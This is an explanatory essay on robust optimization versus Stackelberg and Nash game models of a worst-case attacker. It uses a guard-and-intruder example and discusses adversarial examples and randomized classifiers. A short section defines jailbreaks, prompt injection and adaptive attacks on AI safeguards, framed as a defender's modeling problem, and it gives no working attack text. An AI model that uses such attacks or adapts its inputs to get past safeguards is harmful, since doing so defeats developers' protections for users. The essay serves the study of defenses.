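# Fixed uncertainty sets and adaptive attackers: two ways to model the worst case

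## Uncertainty sets, games and attacks on AI: the basic ideas

Robust optimization and game theory are two mathematical approaches to decisions that may turn out badly. In robust optimization, a decision-maker specifies the set of possible outcomes and chooses the decision whose worst result over that set is the least bad. In game theory, the decision-maker faces someone else who also makes choices and has aims. Security work draws on both approaches to study a defender, who protects a system, and an attacker, who tries to make it fail. Developers of AI systems are defenders in this sense, because some people try to get around the limits developers set on those systems.

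### One guard, two sites

A company has a warehouse and an office, and one guard, who can protect only one of them. An intruder in the unguarded warehouse costs the company 10, in some unit of money, and an intruder in the unguarded office costs it 4. A guarded site suffers no loss. (All the figures in this example are fictitious.)

Under the robust approach, the company compares the worst case for each placement of the guard. If the guard is at the warehouse, the worst case is a break-in at the office, which costs 4. If the guard is at the office, the worst case is a break-in at the warehouse, which costs 10. The company therefore puts the guard at the warehouse. It needs no view about who might break in, why, or how likely a break-in is.

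Now suppose the company does know something about the intruder. He is a thief who checks where the guard is before he acts. The office holds cash worth 3 to him. The warehouse holds heavy goods that he could barely sell, so robbing it would leave him 1 worse off than staying at home, even if nobody were there. If he meets the guard, he loses 5.

| | Thief enters warehouse | Thief enters office | Thief stays at home |
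|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at warehouse | company loses 0, thief gets −5 | company loses 4, thief gets 3 | company loses 0, thief gets 0 |
| Guard at office | company loses 10, thief gets −1 | company loses 0, thief gets −5 | company loses 0, thief gets 0 |

If the guard stands at the warehouse, the thief does best to rob the office, and the company loses 4. If the guard stands at the office, the thief does best to stay at home, and the company loses nothing. The company should therefore put the guard at the office. It loses 4 under the robust plan because that plan puts the guard at the warehouse, to prevent a burglary that this thief would never commit.

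The company could be wrong about the intruder, though. If he is an arsonist who wants to do as much damage as he can and the guard is at the office, he will attack the warehouse and the company will lose 10. A guard at the warehouse limits the loss to 4 against either kind of intruder. The office is the better post on average only if the chance of an arsonist is below 40 percent. Choosing a post this way requires some estimate of that chance, which the robust approach does not need.

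### Robust optimization

Let x stand for the defender's decision, y for what the attacker or nature does, and L(x, y) for the defender's loss. The uncertainty set U contains every y against which the decision must hold. The robust problem is then:

min over x of max over y in U of L(x, y)

It reads from the inside out. For each x, we find the y in U that does the most damage, then we pick the x for which that damage is smallest. This x is the robust solution. In the guard's case, U has three members (a break-in at the warehouse, a break-in at the office, no break-in), and the robust solution is to guard the warehouse, where the worst loss is 4.

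Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, studied decisions made from data when the statistician doesn't know which probability distribution produced them. He called a decision rule a minimax solution if it minimizes the largest expected loss over all the distributions that might be the true one. He thought such a rule was generally reasonable for someone who has no prior probabilities to put on those distributions. Wald also treated the problem as a two-player game. In the version given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game*, nature chooses the random process, the statistician chooses the decision rule, and nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. Treating nature as an opponent is a way to find the worst case, and doesn't imply that nature actually gains from the statistician's mistakes.

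Optimization researchers took up the worst case later. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, defined the permissible plans using sets of possible data instead of the usual single numbers. Little followed until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, gave the approach a general form. Their decision-maker knows only that the data lie in the set U, and the decision must satisfy the constraints for all data in U. They had engineering in mind, where violating a physical constraint can wreck a chemical process or bring down a structure.

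One of their examples is a truss, a frame of thin bars. They first computed the stiffest design for a single expected load. Under a different force only a tenth as large, that frame's compliance (their measure of how far it gives way) was more than 3,000 times its compliance under the expected load. So they widened U to include the expected load and every load up to a tenth of its size, and solved the problem again. The new frame's compliance under the expected load was 1.0024, compared with 1 for the first design. Its highest compliance under the small loads was 1.003, compared with more than 3,360 for the first design.

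Ben-Tal and Nemirovski regarded Soyster's model as the most conservative version of the approach, since it protects against every uncertain number going wrong at once. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim offered a way to adjust the degree of caution. The survey *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes their method. The defender picks a number Γ, the budget of uncertainty, and U contains only the cases in which at most Γ of the uncertain quantities depart from their expected values. The model ignores uncertainty when Γ is zero and becomes the same as Soyster's when Γ covers every uncertain quantity.

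An uncertainty set guarantees the defender that, for every y in U, the loss does not exceed the value of the robust problem. The defender doesn't have to estimate how likely each y is, which helps when data are scarce or past frequencies are a poor guide. But the guarantee doesn't cover any y outside U. If the company has a third site and forgot to list it, the guarantee puts no limit on the loss from a break-in there. A larger U covers more cases, but its worst case is never milder and often harsher, so the defender may have to give up performance in ordinary conditions to prepare for it.

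The amount of performance lost to robustness varies a good deal. For the truss it was close to nothing. Bertsimas and colleagues measured it for an investor with ten risky assets and 300 months of past returns, comparing three robust methods with an exact one that takes the past returns as the true distribution. When that assumption held, the exact method did better, but it reduced the probability of losing money by at most about 2 to 3 percent compared with the robust methods. When they altered each return at random by up to 2 percent, at least one robust method beat the exact one every time. The method with a budget of uncertainty had looked too cautious on the original data, but the alterations hardly affected its results. This was a single random trial, though they call the result typical.

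Budgets can also come with a bound on the probability of failure. Suppose that a constraint has n uncertain coefficients, which vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values. A plan that withstands any Γ of them going wrong then violates the constraint with a probability of at most e^(−Γ²/2n). For 100 coefficients and a budget of 30, this is about 1.1 percent. The bound is useful for market prices or material strengths, to the extent that these are independent. It does not apply to a burglar, because he looks for a combination of doors that will work instead of trying doors independently and at random. Only the guarantee over U still holds against him.

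### Players, leaders and followers

In game theory, a player is a party whose choice affects the result and who prefers some results to others. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player, and v(x, y) is the attacker's payoff. A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff for them, given what the other player does. For example, when the guard is at the office, the thief's best response is to stay at home.

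A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so that v(x, y) = L(x, y). The arsonist's game against the company is zero-sum, but the thief's is not, because when the guard is at the office, both the thief and the company would rather the thief stayed at home than entered the warehouse.

Wald took the standard form of the zero-sum game from the mathematician John von Neumann. Two players each choose without knowing the other's choice, and one then pays the other an amount that depends on both choices. A pure strategy is one definite action, while a mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with stated probabilities. For example, the company could draw lots each morning so that the guard spends five days in seven at the warehouse on average. This lowers the company's expected loss if the arsonist cannot learn the result.

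A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. For example, "guard at the office, thief at home" is an equilibrium because the thief cannot gain by going out, and the company, which is losing nothing, cannot gain by moving the guard. If the guard is at the warehouse and the thief is in the office, the company would rather have the guard at the office, so that pair is not an equilibrium.

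Nash equilibrium suits players who choose at the same moment or out of each other's sight. In the example, however, the guard is already at his post when the thief arrives. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed this order of play in 1934, in a book on competition between firms whose English translation is *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). One firm, the leader, moves first, and the followers move after it. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2023), in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*, trace back to him the whole field of bilevel optimization, in which a leader chooses while anticipating that a follower will then solve a problem of his own. With the defender as leader, the problem is:

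min over x of L(x, y), where y maximizes v(x, y)

Fixing x first and letting the other side respond is called commitment, and the best commitment together with the response to it is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The formula is incomplete if the follower has several equally good replies. Beck and colleagues distinguish an optimistic version, in which he picks the reply that is best for the leader, from a pessimistic one, in which he picks the reply that is worst for her. The difference can be large. If an unguarded warehouse were worth 0 to the thief instead of −1, a company that put its guard at the office would lose nothing in the optimistic version and 10 in the pessimistic one.

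The robust problem and the leader's problem differ in the inner step. The robust defender prepares for the y in U with the largest L, and the leader prepares for the y with the largest v. *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of the second agent's objective. In robust optimization, this agent is usually not a person, and its only objective is to harm the decision-maker. A follower can have any objective, including harm, so the paper considers the bilevel form more general.

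### Attacks on AI systems

A safeguard is any measure that stops misuse of an AI system, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, or banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input with which a user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Prompt injection is hostile text that an attacker puts in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the instructions of its user, who is usually the victim.

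A static attack set is a list of attacks that testers collected before testing the defense. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises in response to the particular defense. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or scenarios, depending on the study's definition, in which the attack works. This definition can greatly change the figure. For example, if testers try each of 100 forbidden requests ten times and exactly one try succeeds for each request, the rate is 10 percent of attempts but 100 percent of requests.

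In the notation above, x is the developer's choice of safeguards, y is the attacker's text, L is the harm and v is the attacker's gain. A static attack set is then an uncertainty set that is a finite list. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski objected to such lists even for engineering data, because describing quite simple sets takes an unrealistic number of scenarios, and they preferred smooth shapes such as ellipsoids. An engineer can draw an ellipsoid around an expected load, but the sentences a person might type into a chatbot have no such obvious boundary. A tester who uses a list instead has a guarantee only for the items on it.

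An adaptive attack looks more like a player's best response. But a developer who models the attacker as a player has to specify v, and attackers may want money, a forbidden answer or the satisfaction of breaking something. The company could post its guard at the office only because it knew what cash and heavy goods were worth to the thief. A developer who guesses v wrong is in the same position as the company on the night the arsonist comes. Using a set avoids that guess, but the developer has to say in advance what people will try, and some of them will decide that after seeing how the safeguards behave.

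## Four assumptions about the opponent

Robust optimization already includes a reaction to the defender's decision. In the formula min over x of max over y in U of L(x, y), the maximum is inside the minimum, so the worst y can be different for each x, as it was for the guard's two posts. The common contrast between a passive nature in robust optimization and an opponent who reacts in game theory is therefore wrong about robust optimization.

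The robust model fixes the set and the aim. The set U stays the same whatever the defender decides, and the model always picks the y in U that harms the defender most. The thief in the earlier example did not fit the model because he wanted cash rather than damage, although his habit of checking where the guard was did fit.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose, in a simpler version of the company's problem, that there is one guard and two equally valuable sites. An intruder costs the company 1 at the unguarded site and nothing at the guarded one. The company loses 1 if the intruder sees where the guard is before picking a site, but 0 if the intruder has to pick first and the company can then send the guard there. So min max L is 1 and max min L is 0. Min max L can never be smaller than max min L, because moving last is an advantage. Random choices are useful only when the two values differ.

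### Ability, aim, sight and return

Any worst-case model must make four separate assumptions about the opponent: what it can do, what it wants, what it sees, and whether it can return. For example, an arsonist may or may not know where the guard is, and a thief may come once or every night.

| | Classical robust optimization | Simultaneous play | Leader-follower play |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the opponent can do | Anything in U | Anything on a known list of actions | Anything on a known list of actions |
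| What it wants | The largest loss for the defender | Its own highest payoff | Its own highest payoff |
| What it sees before it acts | The decision x | Nothing | The leader's action, or only the probabilities |
| Whether it can return | No | No | No |

In the robust column, "sees the decision x" is a precaution. The guarantee holds whether the intruder has watched the guard arrive or knows nothing.

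According to *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017), both players in simultaneous play usually know all the possible actions and payoffs, and know that the other is trying to do well. From this, an intruder who sees nothing can often still work out the odds that a sensible company would use.

The last row describes the basic versions of the three models, all of which cover a single round. Modeling repeated play, in which attackers learn and defenders make repairs, requires further assumptions about what each side remembers.

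### One guard and a coin

Suppose the company tosses a fair coin each evening to decide where the guard goes. Whether this helps depends on what the intruder sees.

If the attacker knows about the coin but not how it landed, each site is empty half the time, so the expected loss is 1/2 whichever he picks. If he sees the result, he attacks the empty site and the company loses 1, as it would with a fixed placement. If he chooses his target without seeing anything, the expected loss is again 1/2.

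A fair coin is the best the company can do here. If the guard is at the first site with probability p, an intruder who knows p goes to the site less likely to be guarded, so the expected loss is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest when p is 1/2. The coin keeps the expected loss at 1/2 however the intruder chooses a site. A fixed guard does as well only if the intruder doesn't know where the guard is and picks each site equally often.

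Whether the intruder knows the odds makes no difference in this game, because in a two-player zero-sum game the best probabilities to commit to are the same as the equilibrium probabilities in simultaneous play (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that min max and max min are equal once both sides may randomize. In the guard's case both equal 1/2, whereas with fixed choices min max is 1 and max min is 0.

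However, the 1/2 is an average for one visit. If the company tosses a new coin every night and the intruder comes on five nights, he has a 31/32 chance of finding an empty site at least once, even if he learns nothing between visits.

Outside zero-sum games, the difference between seeing the odds and seeing the result can be larger. Conitzer uses this game, in which each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

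| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower move at the same time, the leader plays up, because up gives her more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so she gets 1. If she can commit to down, he plays right and she gets 2. If she commits to odds of 49 percent up and 51 percent down, right is still slightly better for him, and she gets 2.49 on average. By moving the odds closer to even, she can get as close to 2.5 as she likes. But this works only if he acts on the odds alone. If he sees which action she has drawn before he moves, he responds to that action, and she can't do better than the 2 she gets from committing to down.

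Alvim and colleagues give a security example in which the draw has to stay hidden. Don wants to know whether he is richer than Alice without revealing his own amount to her. A trusted server compares the two amounts, but Alice may intercept the answer, and she can choose what amount to report. In the simplest version, each amount is either 0 or 1, and Don picks at random between two programs for the comparison. If Alice knows which program is running, she can report the amount that makes the answer reveal Don's secret completely. If she doesn't know, the draw is fair, and Don's two possible amounts are equally likely, her chance of guessing his amount correctly, calculated from the programs' outputs, is three in four. Her chance without the answer would be one in two, so the draw halves the improvement she would have gained from the answer.

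### When a robust decision-maker should randomize

A robust decision is usually one fixed choice. In *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) asked when a random choice would be better for someone who faces unknown probabilities but no strategic opponent. Their decision-maker lists the probability distributions that might be true and plans for the worst of them.

In one of their examples, a player names red or blue and then draws a ball from an urn that holds an unknown mix of the two colors. She pays a dollar if the ball has the color she named and wins a dollar if it doesn't. Whichever color she names, all the balls might have that color, so in the worst case she is certain to lose a dollar. If she picks the color by flipping a fair coin, her expected result is zero for every possible mix. This is the guard's problem with an urn in place of the intruder.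 The coin works because the mix of balls can't depend on how the coin lands.

The gain from randomizing can be much larger with more options. In an urn with K colors, a player who picks at random pays the dollar only once in K draws on average. The gain also depends on whether the defender is hiding something or guarding sites. Someone who hides a valuable object at random in one of ten places loses it with probability 0.1 if the thief can search only one place. A single guard who covers one of ten equal sites at random leaves an expected loss of 0.9, only slightly better than the loss of 1 from a fixed placement.

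Delage and colleagues also describe a manager who must choose one of five projects. Each project has a good and a bad outcome, nominally equally likely, but the true chances may be worse, within a limit on the total error across all the projects. The best single choice guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million. A draw among three of the projects, with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 percent, guarantees $1.48 million. If the manager picks a single project, the whole error may fall on that one. The probabilities in the draw are set so that the error does about the same harm whichever of the three projects it falls on. If it is concentrated on any one of them, it lowers her expected value by between $0.82 million and $0.83 million, by a calculation from their figures.

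Randomizing doesn't help when the decision-maker can average her options directly and the measure of risk is convex, which means roughly that the risk of a blend of two options is never higher than the average of their risks. An investor choosing between two funds, for example, can put half her money in each instead of flipping a coin. The gain from randomizing appears when the choices are indivisible, such as where to post a guard, which project to fund, or which road to close.

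The value of randomizing also depends on whether the defender cares about the average over her own coin tosses. With a fair coin, the company's expected loss is 1/2, but on any given night it may still lose 1. A company that judges a plan only by its largest possible loss gains nothing from the coin. Delage and colleagues prove that for almost every measure of risk under unknown probabilities, there is some problem in which randomizing is strictly better. The largest possible loss is the exception among the measures they study, because it does not satisfy the continuity condition their theorem requires.

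Other measures, such as *conditional value at risk*, lie between the average and the maximum. Conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If the company averages over the worst half of its nights, the result is still 1, and the coin still doesn't help. *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk-Averse Network Interdiction Problems* applies this measure to a defender who closes routes at random, and includes her own random choice among the risks.

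Another difficulty is that the defender may not want to obey the draw. In the earlier example, an intruder cost the company 10 at an unguarded warehouse and 4 at an unguarded office. If the guard is at the warehouse five days in seven, the expected loss is about 2.86 at either site, compared with 4 for the fixed robust plan. But on a morning when the draw sends him to the office, a manager who repeats the robust calculation finds a worst case of 10 and is tempted to send him to the warehouse instead. If she does this every time, he is always at the warehouse and the worst case is 4 again. Delage and colleagues suggest that decision-makers bind themselves, for instance by having a third party carry out the draw or by agreeing to pay a penalty for departing from it.

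For a security problem, the crucial assumption is that the opponent can't see the result of the random draw. Unlike an urn, a burglar may look through the window and respond to what he sees. Whether the defender should also keep the odds secret is a separate question.

### Closing roads at random

Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, studied an opponent who learns something about the other player's choice before acting. The opponent sends as much material as possible through a network, and the other player, the interdictor, removes a fixed number Γ of links to stop it. For example, the police might close roads to stop a smuggler. In the standard problem, the smuggler sees which roads are closed before he chooses his routes. In the randomized version, he knows only the probability of each set of closures.

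A fictitious case shows how much this can matter. A smuggler sends loads to a depot along a thousand small tracks, each able to carry one load, and from there to a city along ten wide roads. The police can close nine tracks or roads. If the smuggler sees the closures, closing nine wide roads is useless, because he sends all 1,000 loads down the tenth. The best fixed plan is to close nine tracks, which lets 991 loads through. If the police instead close nine of the ten wide roads at random and he has to assign his loads before seeing the closures, on average only 100 arrive.

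Bertsimas and colleagues prove that randomizing lets the interdictor do as well as if she knew the planned flow in advance. Randomizing helps the guard less, since the coin gets him only halfway from 1 to 0. The results differ because the smuggler can divide his loads among the roads and so gains nothing by randomizing, whereas an intruder can't be partly at the warehouse and partly elsewhere. The interdictor's gain is still limited, because the flow that gets through with a fixed plan is at most Γ + 1 times the flow under the best random plan. With nine closures the limit is a factor of ten, and the example above comes close to it.

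The result also depends on what the smuggler can do after the closures. Bertsimas and colleagues compare a version in which material can still change course within the planned flow with one in which it must stay on its assigned path. The random plan may let through up to Γ times as much when material can change course. So even a smuggler who could not see the draw beforehand may get more through if he can react to it on the way.

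Randomized robust decisions can be useful even without an opponent. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (Guan and Mišić, 2023) considers a shop that doesn't know how demand responds to its prices. On problems built from real grocery sales, choosing randomly among price lists raised worst-case revenue by as much as 92 percent. The paper also gives conditions under which randomizing doesn't help. One is that the shop can choose from a continuous (convex) range of prices and every possible revenue function is concave, so that charging the average price does at least as well as picking a price at random. Another, for a finite list of prices, is essentially that min max and max min are already equal. A shop could randomize by assigning different price lists to different regions in the right proportions. The plan would still work if everyone could see those prices, provided that the way demand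 responds doesn't depend on which region got which list.

### Randomized classifiers

Machine-learning researchers faced the same question when they tried to protect classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as pictures into categories. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Here U is the set of all changes below a stated size. Adversarial training defends against these attacks by applying robust optimization. For each training example, the developer looks for the change in U that raises the loss most, then adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss under that change.

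Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, asked whether any single classifier could be best against all such attacks. They modeled a zero-sum game in which the attacker knows the classifier and incurs a small penalty for making changes, as would happen if tries were limited or the attacker wanted to avoid detection. The attacker's best response is to alter only the inputs near the boundary between two classes. This moves inputs out of a strip along the boundary where they belonged. The defender's best response is then to assign the strip to the other class, which moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. So no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because one side can always do better by changing.

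Pinot and colleagues then proved that for any fixed classifier there is a mixture of classifiers with a better worst-case guarantee. The mixture uses one of its classifiers, drawn at random, to give the answer instead of having them vote. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their mixture classified 55 percent of the images correctly under a strong attack adapted to it, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training. Against another attack it scored 53 percent, 18 points better than adversarial training.

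Unlike the theorem, which covers the best possible attack, these percentages cover only the attacks that the researchers ran, so a better attack could lower them. Pinot and colleagues note that a number of earlier defenses built from several voting classifiers all failed once attackers adapted to them, which is a reason to be cautious about any such figure.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports earlier tests of several randomized defenses against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Randomness helped against attackers who knew little or only part of the system. It did not stop one who had all the classifier's parameters and fully understood the defense. Hiding the random choice helps little if every version it might select makes the same mistake, because the attacker then needs only one altered picture that fools them all. The guard's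 coin, by contrast, works because no single site is unguarded whichever way it lands.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that min max equals max min when both the attacker and the defender can randomize, so approximate equilibria always exist. To find a good defense, it trains a finite mixture of classifiers. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends earlier robustness guarantees to a broader class of classifiers, including neural networks with random elements.

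Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, objected that these equilibria require sets of strategies that developers don't have in practice. A developer normally trains one network of a given width and depth. They therefore made the developer a leader who commits to one such network and the attacker a follower who sees it. They proved that this game has an equilibrium without randomization. With a particular loss function, the equilibrium network is more accurate under attack than any other network of the same structure, and it is also the network that adversarial training aims to find. This result is compatible with that of Pinot and colleagues, because Gao and colleagues identify the best single network against an attacker who sees it, and a random mixture of networks may still do better if the attacker sees only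 the probabilities.

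## When the robust solution and the Stackelberg equilibrium are the same

A company that knows it faces an arsonist, and that he will look for the guard before he acts, puts its guard at the warehouse and expects to lose 4. The robust calculation led to the same post and the same loss without any knowledge of the intruder. With the thief, the two approaches disagreed. They are certain to agree if four conditions hold:

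- For every decision x, the attacker's payoff v(x, y) ranks his actions in the same order as the defender's loss L(x, y), ties included.
- The actions open to him are exactly the members of U.
- He sees x before he acts.
- For every x, some action in U does at least as much damage as any other.

The proof starts with an arbitrary x. The attacker sees x and picks a y in U that maximizes v(x, y). The last condition ensures that such a y exists. Since v and L rank his actions in the same order, this y also maximizes L(x, y). Whichever best response he picks, the defender loses max over y in U of L(x, y), which is also the loss a robust defender assigns to x. Both defenders therefore minimize the same function of x, so they find the same best decisions and the same value. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *Bilevel Programming Problems*, prove this for an attacker whose payoff is the defender's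 loss.

### Testing the conditions

The two solutions can be the same even if the game isn't zero-sum. An arsonist who values damage at a tenth of the company's loss still ranks his targets by how much the company would lose. His payoff can also include any amount that depends on x alone, such as annoyance at a new fence, because that amount is the same for all his actions.

The attacker's ranking has to match the defender's losses for every x the defender might choose, including random ones. Suppose a vandal gets 5 from an unguarded warehouse, 4 from an unguarded office, and nothing from a guarded site or from staying at home. The company's losses are still 10 and 4. For either fixed post, the vandal's ranking matches the company's losses, so both approaches put the guard at the warehouse. Now suppose the company chooses the post at random each day, and the vandal knows the odds but not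 the day's choice. The robust plan puts the guard at the warehouse five days in seven, with an expected loss of about 2.86. But this vandal prefers the office when the guard is at the warehouse more than five days in nine. A company that knows his payoffs can set the odds just above that and reduce its expected loss to just over 2.22. The approaches now differ because expected values depend on the sizes of the payoffs, and the vandal's payoffs match the company's losses only in order.

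A hostile opponent can also stop short of the worst. Goerigk and colleagues describe a competitor who works against the defender but wants their common market to survive. In their example, the defender can pay 1 for protection. Without it, the opponent can create a situation that no later repair can fix. The robust defender pays, because the robust worst case includes situations with no possible repair. If the opponent always leaves some repair possible, the defender does better not to pay.

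If the attacker can do less than U allows, the robust plan is needlessly cautious. For example, if the arsonist can't get into the warehouse, a guard at the office would prevent all loss. But if U still includes the warehouse, the robust plan puts the guard there and loses 4. If the defender's decision changes what the attacker can do, as building a fence might, both problems need a decision-dependent set U(x). The proof still works with U(x) in place of U, although such problems are usually harder to solve.

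An attacker who doesn't see x may cause a loss smaller than the robust value. An arsonist who hasn't looked for the guard might head for the warehouse because it is worth more, and run into the guard there. The figure of 4 is still a valid upper limit on the company's loss, but it no longer predicts how much damage this arsonist will do.

Adversarial training, which fits a classifier to the worst small changes in its inputs, meets all four conditions. In the game that Gao and colleagues define, the attacker sees the network, may make any change up to a stated size, and gains exactly what the developer loses. A worst change exists because the loss varies continuously and changes of exactly the stated size are allowed. Their equilibrium network is therefore also the solution to adversarial training. They also keep the network's parameters within fixed limits, which guarantees that a best network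 exists. But the conditions hold because of how the game defines the attacker, and someone attacking a real classifier may make a larger change than the game allows.

### When there is no worst action

Goerigk and colleagues prove a version of this result for problems with uncertainty in the constraints. The defender minimizes a cost H(x), and each constraint hᵢ(x, uᵢ) ≤ 0 must hold for every uᵢ in its own set Uᵢ. An uncertain loss L(x, u) also fits this form, because the defender can minimize a new variable t subject to L(x, u) − t ≤ 0 for every u in U.

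They then introduce a follower who maximizes the sum of all the hᵢ. Each uᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so he maximizes every term. If the constraints hold for his choice, they hold for every choice in the uncertainty sets. The leader's problem therefore gives the robust solution, whether the sets are fixed or depend on x.

Each constraint needs its own uᵢ because a follower who maximizes the sum of the constraint values could otherwise pass over a violation. Suppose two constraints shared one u, with values 1 and −3 at u = 1, and −0.5 and −0.5 at u = 2. The follower would pick u = 2, where the sum is −1 instead of −2, and the leader would never learn that u = 1 violates the first constraint.

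The theorem assumes that each set is non-empty, bounded and closed (it includes its boundary), and that the constraints vary continuously with u. Two small examples from Goerigk and colleagues show what can go wrong without these assumptions.

In one example, the leader minimizes x subject to −ux ≤ 1 for every u strictly between −2 and 2. The robust solution is x = −1/2, where −ux equals u/2 and so stays below 1. Now let a follower choose u to maximize −ux. At x = −1/2 he wants u as close to 2 as possible, but since 2 is not in the set, he can always improve on his choice. He therefore has no best response, and the leader's problem excludes x = −1/2. The same happens at every x except 0, where all values of u are equally good for him, so the solution to the leader's problem is 0 instead of −1/2.

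In the other example, the uncertainty set is closed but has no upper limit. The defender wants x as large as possible between 0 and 2, subject to −x/u ≤ 0 for every u of at least 1. Every x in that range satisfies the constraint, so the robust solution is 2. When x > 0, a follower who maximizes −x/u can always do better by choosing a larger u. Again he has a best response only at x = 0, so the leader's problem gives 0.

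The two problems differ here because a solution to the leader's problem must include the follower's reply, whereas a robust solution only has to satisfy the constraints. A real attacker would settle for u = 1.999. If the attacker's payoff is the defender's loss and he accepts any action within ε of the most damage possible, every x has a reply, and the loss is within ε of the robust value.

For attacks on language models, the existence of a worst action is the least doubtful of the four conditions. A model's inputs have a maximum length and are made from a finite set of characters, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and at least one of them does the most harm. Nobody could search them all, but the condition only requires that a worst input exists.

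### When the attacker is indifferent

An attacker may have several best responses that do very different amounts of damage. The optimistic version of the defender's problem breaks ties in her favor, and the pessimistic version breaks them against her. Game theorists call the optimistic solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. According to Som and colleagues, the pessimistic version is more common in game theory, while optimization researchers have mostly studied the optimistic one because it is easier to handle.

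Whether the company is optimistic or pessimistic about what an indifferent thief will do can change its decision as well as its forecast. Suppose an unguarded warehouse is worth 0 to the thief, the same as staying at home. An optimistic company assumes the thief will stay at home, so it guards the office and expects no loss. A pessimistic company fears that the thief will enter the warehouse, so it guards the warehouse and accepts a loss of 4 at the office.

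The company can do better by breaking the tie itself. If it sends the guard to the warehouse one day in a hundred, chosen at random, entering the warehouse is worth −0.05 to the thief on average and entering the office is worth −4.92. Staying at home is strictly best for him, and the company loses nothing. This works only if he knows the odds and can't see where the guard is that day.

Conitzer's game, in which the leader could get as close to 2.5 as she liked, works the same way. At exactly even odds, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader gets 2.5 if he goes right but 0.5 if he goes left. A pessimistic leader therefore stops just short of even odds. She has no best commitment, because she can always move a little closer.

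The optimistic calculation can also give the leader a cost that no reply achieves. In an example from Som and colleagues, the leader picks x between 0 and 1, the follower picks y between 0 and 1, and the leader's cost is x − y. If x is above 0, the follower's best reply is y = 1, and the leader's cost is x − 1. If x is 0, the follower is equally happy with every y below 1 and rejects only y = 1. The optimistic calculation gives x = 0 a cost of −1, the limit as y approaches 1, which is lower than the cost of any other x. But whatever y below 1 the follower picks at x = 0, the leader's cost is above −1, and a small enough positive x would have been better. So the game has no equilibrium in which the follower replies optimally to every x and the leader chooses optimally given those replies.

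When the four conditions hold, all the attacker's best responses do the same damage, so none of this matters. Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*, use this to protect control systems against false signals. The defender picks a safe region, which is the range of operating conditions that the controls must be able to keep the system within. The attacker sees the region and then picks, within a budget, the set of false signals that can occur. The payoff is a safety margin. A positive margin is how far inside the region's edges the controls can keep the system, and a negative margin is how far the edges would have to move outward for the controls to keep the system inside them. The defender wants a large margin and the attacker wants a small one, so the game is zero-sum.

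Their example is a simplified model of a power grid with a generator and a battery. The attacker has a budget of 0.6 to divide between disturbing the frequency and disturbing the power, and disturbing the power uses up the budget twice as fast. Because of the shape of the margin function, one of three choices is always at least as good for him as any other: use none of the budget, put it all into frequency, or put it all into power. The best safe region is a hexagon. Its margin is 0.64 whether he puts everything into frequency or everything into power, on a scale where the operating limits are at 1. Dividing the budget evenly would leave the defender with a margin of 0.76. The attacker therefore has two best responses, and the defender doesn't need to know which one he will use.

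The best box-shaped region has a margin of only 0.48. These figures assume the controls can respond to each disturbance and false signal after observing it. If they can't, the best margin falls to 0.16, and a box does as well as a hexagon. The example shows that the method can be computed exactly, but it is a two-variable model, not a test on a working grid.

Although this attacker chooses the uncertainty set, the game is still a robust optimization problem, because the collection of sets he can choose from doesn't depend on what the defender does. The members of U are themselves sets of signals. If the controls can observe every signal, the defender can get the same result by merging all those sets into one and protecting against every signal in it.

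### Nash equilibrium requires more

The robust solution and the Stackelberg equilibrium agree with or without randomization, but agreement with a Nash equilibrium often requires it. For example, having the guard at the warehouse and the arsonist in the office is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because with the arsonist in the office, the company would rather move the guard.

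In a zero-sum game, a pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every x and y,

L(x\*, y) ≤ L(x\*, y\*) ≤ L(x, y\*)

The left-hand inequality means that a defender who chooses x\* never loses more than L(x\*, y\*), so min max L is at most L(x\*, y\*). The right-hand inequality means that even a defender who knew y\* in advance couldn't lose less than L(x\*, y\*), so max min L is at least L(x\*, y\*). Since max min L is never larger than min max L, the two are equal. For the company and the arsonist, with fixed choices, min max L is 4 and max min L is 0, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

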